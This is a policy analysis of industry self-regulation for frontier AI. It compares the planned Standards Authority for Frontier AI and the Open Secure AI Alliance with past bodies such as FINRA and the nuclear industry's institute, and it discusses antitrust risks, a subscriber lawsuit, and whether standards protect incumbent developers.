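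King and Lenox could run their test only because federal law required plants to report toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. No law requires AI developers to publish comparable figures on fraud or image abuse, so researchers would have trouble showing that a voluntary AI body had failed in the same way.

American nuclear power is the best case for self-regulation. Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes its methods. The title refers to the owners' fear that another accident anywhere could close every plant. Inspection teams that included staff from other utilities spent about two weeks at a plant and graded it. The institute revealed the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor grade was humiliating.

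Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The regulator had also tightened its rules, so the institute doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement.

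Unlike AI developers, most of the utilities were regional monopolies and didn't compete for customers, so one could show its mistakes to another without losing business.

FINRA's members do compete, and its authority rests on law. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to it, so expulsion can put the brokerage out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

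Critics consider FINRA too lenient despite its legal power. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former head of enforcement considers its fines too low, because some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. A consultancy that advises securities litigators found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. The consultancy's clients make money from suing brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

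FINRA's powers have legal limits too. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably doesn't allow a private body to do that without government oversight. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, examines whether a similar body for AI would survive such a challenge. A purely private association avoids this problem, but it can only end a company's membership, not bar it from the industry.

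### What AI companies have done with their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by then. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

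Wang and colleagues scored what the companies had disclosed. A company that received a zero may still have protected its weights well and said little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But nobody outside the company could tell, and a company is under little pressure to keep a promise that outsiders can't check.

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) judged twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably by copying one another. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so the scores don't directly measure how companies handle fraud or image abuse. But companies that are vague about the risks they call most serious are unlikely to have been more precise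 about lesser ones.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). The federal government would oversee the body, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier". Developers would submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States.

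The idea won unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, according to Kahn. The Trump administration considered a similar watchdog (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The federal part collapsed when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) describes the dispute.

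Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September. The fullest public account of the plan is 李's Chinese retelling of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The founders hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced an opening date or a chief executive.

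In September, the working group had still not settled several questions that will determine whether the Authority works. It had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the government's testing centre, which some of the group thought had too few resources. It had not set the membership rules either. It expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The companies have not said what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

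The table sets the plan beside the three older bodies. The entries are judgements.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | US nuclear power | FINRA | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Moderate | Fairly strong for runaway agents, weak for fraud |
| Real inspection | No | Yes | Yes, though critics find it lenient | Undecided |
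| Expulsion hurts | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| State behind it | Only through ordinary pollution law | Yes, a regulator that can shut plants | Yes, by statute | Not yet |

As reported, the plan looks more like Responsible Care than FINRA. The founders could change that without waiting for Congress. If insurers, banks and government buyers refused to deal with developers that the Authority had not certified, expulsion would be expensive. The Authority's accredited auditors could also provide the inspection, provided that developers could not choose a lenient auditor or limit what the auditor saw.

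However, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose auditors before the Authority has accredited any. The Authority could then end up approving arrangements that its own founders had already made.

One advantage of a private body over a government one is that it doesn't answer to the president. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and a regulator answerable to the White House could become lax or selective when he wished. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead. This is a fair objection to a regulator under presidential control, but the proposed Authority would be independent of government while being founded by the companies it would judge. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation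 Must Not Replace a Broader...*, is more cautious, concluding from finance that such bodies can be part of regulation but never all of it.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members, and eight days later it had more than 120. It can't have inspected the new members in that time, so its size is evidence of interest but not of good conduct.

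The Alliance's members mainly contribute software. According to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft supplied PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Okta supplied a way to give agents verifiable identities. Amazon provided a language for writing rules about who may access what. These tools need little enforcement, because each works for whoever installs it even if other members contribute nothing. The Alliance can therefore be useful without meeting most of the four conditions. However, the reporting duties it has proposed through SAFE, its planned exchange for incidents and near misses, would need enforcement.

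The Alliance also includes companies that buy AI, such as Visa, Capital One and BlackRock, whereas the Authority's three founders all sell it. A seller has reason to keep a common standard easy to meet, while a bank that will lose money when an agent misbehaves has reason to want a strict one. If the Alliance's buyers wrote the same security requirements into their contracts, they could put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even if those companies never joined. The buyers would have to choose the requirements separately or take legal advice first, since an agreement among buyers can also break competition law.

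Neither body is organised around the hazards that most often hurt ordinary people.

| Hazard | Planned Authority | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | Testing and incident rules | Security tools and SAFE |
| A new model can carry out advanced cyberattacks | Testing before release | Tools for defenders |
| Criminals send fraudulent messages in bulk | Not among its reported functions | Not a main aim, though members include banks and payment firms |
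| People make sexualised images of others | At most, watermarking | Not covered |
| A chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to self-harm | Not among its reported functions | Not covered |

Hassabis lists watermarking AI-generated images among good practices for developers. A watermark can help show that a picture is fake, but a schoolgirl whose classmates are passing it round suffers much the same harm. The two bodies both cover break-ins by AI agents and could write incompatible rules for them. Merging the bodies would do little about fraud, image abuse or harm to vulnerable users, because neither has taken on that work. The Authority could still cover some of it by widening its definition of a reportable incident.

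### Where Chinese developers stand

Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so a standard that leaves those companies out would not cover these models. Hassabis would apply his framework to frontier models from any country. Kahn points out that if passing the tests became a condition of sale in the United States, foreign companies would have to pass them to reach American users.

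That would work fairly well for a hosted service but much less well for published weights, because someone in Ohio could download a model from a foreign site whatever its status in American law. A rule could bind American hosts and cloud companies, which would make uncertified models less convenient to get, but people could still get them. The Authority will have even less influence than that while it remains voluntary.

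Relations between the two sides are also poor. The Authority's founders share information to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, and American security agencies have accused six of those companies by name. A developer is unlikely to report its flaws to an organisation run by competitors who accuse it of theft. Kahn reports that China's president used a speech in July to promote open-source AI and China's own World AI Cooperation Organization.

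Chinese developers have also made safety pledges. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that December. Like the American pledges, these are hard for outsiders to check, but they give the two sides something to discuss. A narrow exchange of information would be a more realistic start than shared membership in one body. For example, a Chinese developer could accept reports of an agent vulnerability from a neutral coordinator without joining an American body or revealing anything about its training.

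### What competition law allows

Companies that coordinate on safety are still competitors. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law on agreements does not stop a company from deciding alone to delay a product or refuse certain requests.

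Sharing security information carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details of a threat differ from prices and business plans. The same reasoning should cover sharing a jailbreak or a list of fake bank websites. The risk grows if recipients agree in advance to close every account on a shared list, which could look like a joint boycott of those customers. Lantern, the child-protection exchange, requires each company to investigate for itself, which protects innocent users and makes a boycott charge harder to prove.

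Setting a common standard is usually lawful as well, but the procedure matters. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote it, paid for them to attend the meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the scheme from antitrust law as lobbying. The steel companies argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and they may have believed it. An AI body whose closed-model members voted to declare open weights unsafe would face the same suspicion, even if they sincerely believed it.

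Agreeing to slow down or withhold products carries the most antitrust risk. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected this argument as an attack on competition itself. Rival developers that agreed to delay their next models would have to explain why their case was different.

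The table rates some possible agreements. The ratings are judgements, and the details of a real agreement could change them.

| Agreement among rivals | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks and fraudulent web addresses | Low | Reveals little about prices or plans |
| Publish a common test and let each company use the results as it likes | Low | Gives buyers information and removes no product |
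| Block requests to undress real people | Fairly low | Few lawful customers lose anything |
| Close every account on a shared list | Moderate | May amount to a boycott |
| Deny certification to all open-weight models | High if competitors control the vote | May exclude rivals |
| Delay all new models for six months | High | Leaves customers with less choice |

Competition law can also protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, though each company had the technology to do better. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated a common refusal rate as a target, since none would then have a reason to exceed it.

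### A lawsuit and a request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the makers of those products in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

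Much of the alleged agreement took place in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of the other three companies voiced support the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

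To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed to something. Four executives who publicly agree that slower progress would be wise are expressing an opinion, and courts require more than similar statements or behaviour to infer an agreement. Private talks might help the plaintiffs more. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing such a body before the essay appeared. But talks about testing and auditing don't amount to an agreement on release dates, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove that subscribers lost something.

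Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief said the same at a Washington briefing and compared the companies' work to safety cooperation between airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Both may be right, because Amodei was proposing a slowdown and OpenAI was mostly defending common standards.

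The request drew criticism in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. The FTC's chairman questioned the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and an exemption at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article says the companies sought a broad exemption, which differs from what Amodei requested in his essay.

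In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat it as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection if competing AI companies agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so this was not a poll of the profession. But one might expect a business group's contributors to be relatively friendly to an exemption, which makes their opposition more telling.

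The Justice Department and the FTC last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in 2024. They are now writing replacements, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until those appear, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. The antitrust lawyer Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

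Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. By September the bill had become part of an annual defence bill, according to a source quoted by Claims Journal. The exemption would help with break-ins by agents, but it doesn't mention fraud, sexualised images or vulnerable users, where the information companies could usefully share is already the least likely to break the law. If Congress passes the bill, cautious lawyers might conclude that warnings outside its list are riskier than before. Congress could prevent that by stating in the bill that the list doesn't restrict other lawful sharing.

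Competition law is a reason for care, but it does not justify inaction on most hazards short of catastrophe. Federal supervision of the Authority would help more than an antitrust waiver for conversations. Courts have sometimes held that antitrust law does not apply to conduct in the securities industry that the SEC closely supervises, and Congress could provide similar protection for an AI body overseen by a public agency. The Authority lost the prospect of both this protection and compulsory membership when the federal plan collapsed.

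### Do standards protect incumbents?

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel, and compliance costs lend his charge some support. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. The large developer could sincerely support the audit on safety grounds and still benefit when the start-up stops competing.

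The Authority's defenders can reply that Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and so nearly all start-ups and academic work. Meta is also expected to stay out, though it can easily afford an audit. A respected certificate may help an unknown company more than a famous one, because a hospital has little else to judge the unknown company by. This defence is convincing as long as the threshold stays high and the founders don't control it. A low threshold, or one that moved whenever an open model became popular, would support Gomez's charge.

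Exempting small and less capable models is a problem for hazards short of catastrophe, because a model doesn't need frontier capabilities to make a fake nude image of a classmate or write a fake message from a bank. A threshold based on benchmark scores would exempt most of the small sites that make sexualised images, while imposing duties on companies whose models already refuse to make them. Most duties should therefore depend on what a product does and how many people use it, and a few should apply to products of any size.

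| Developer or product | Possible duties |
|---|---|
| Any product that edits photographs of people | A filter against undressing and a quick way for victims to complain |
| Any developer offering a model to the public | A contact who receives warnings, and a short report after serious harm |
| A chatbot with more than a million users | A common test each year and a count of incidents by type |
| The largest developers | Outside audits, and a fee that pays for shared tests and tools |

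Large developers could pay for much of this. If 50 small companies each needed a $50,000 test, the total would be $2.5 million, or 0.025% of one large developer's $10 billion revenue. Any size limit gives some companies a reason to stay just below it or to split a service in two, but the duties in the first two rows remove part of the benefit of doing so. Sites whose business is making abusive images would not join, so controlling them would still depend on the law and on the companies that provide them with services.

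Funders can also gain influence over the rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare a testing body funded by the companies it tests to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated. They propose that only funders outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, possibly through MLCommons. This answers the cartel charge better than a few independent board seats would, because a founder could stop paying without stopping work on the standard. But the outside money would be needed every year, and no government or foundation has yet promised it.

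FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from the industry, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. An AI body could add seats for small developers, open-model developers and groups representing victims, publish its reasons for each standard, and let a rejected company appeal to someone who doesn't work for a competitor. Its standards should also be minimums, so that a developer that finds a better way to stop fraud can use it without waiting for its rivals to agree.
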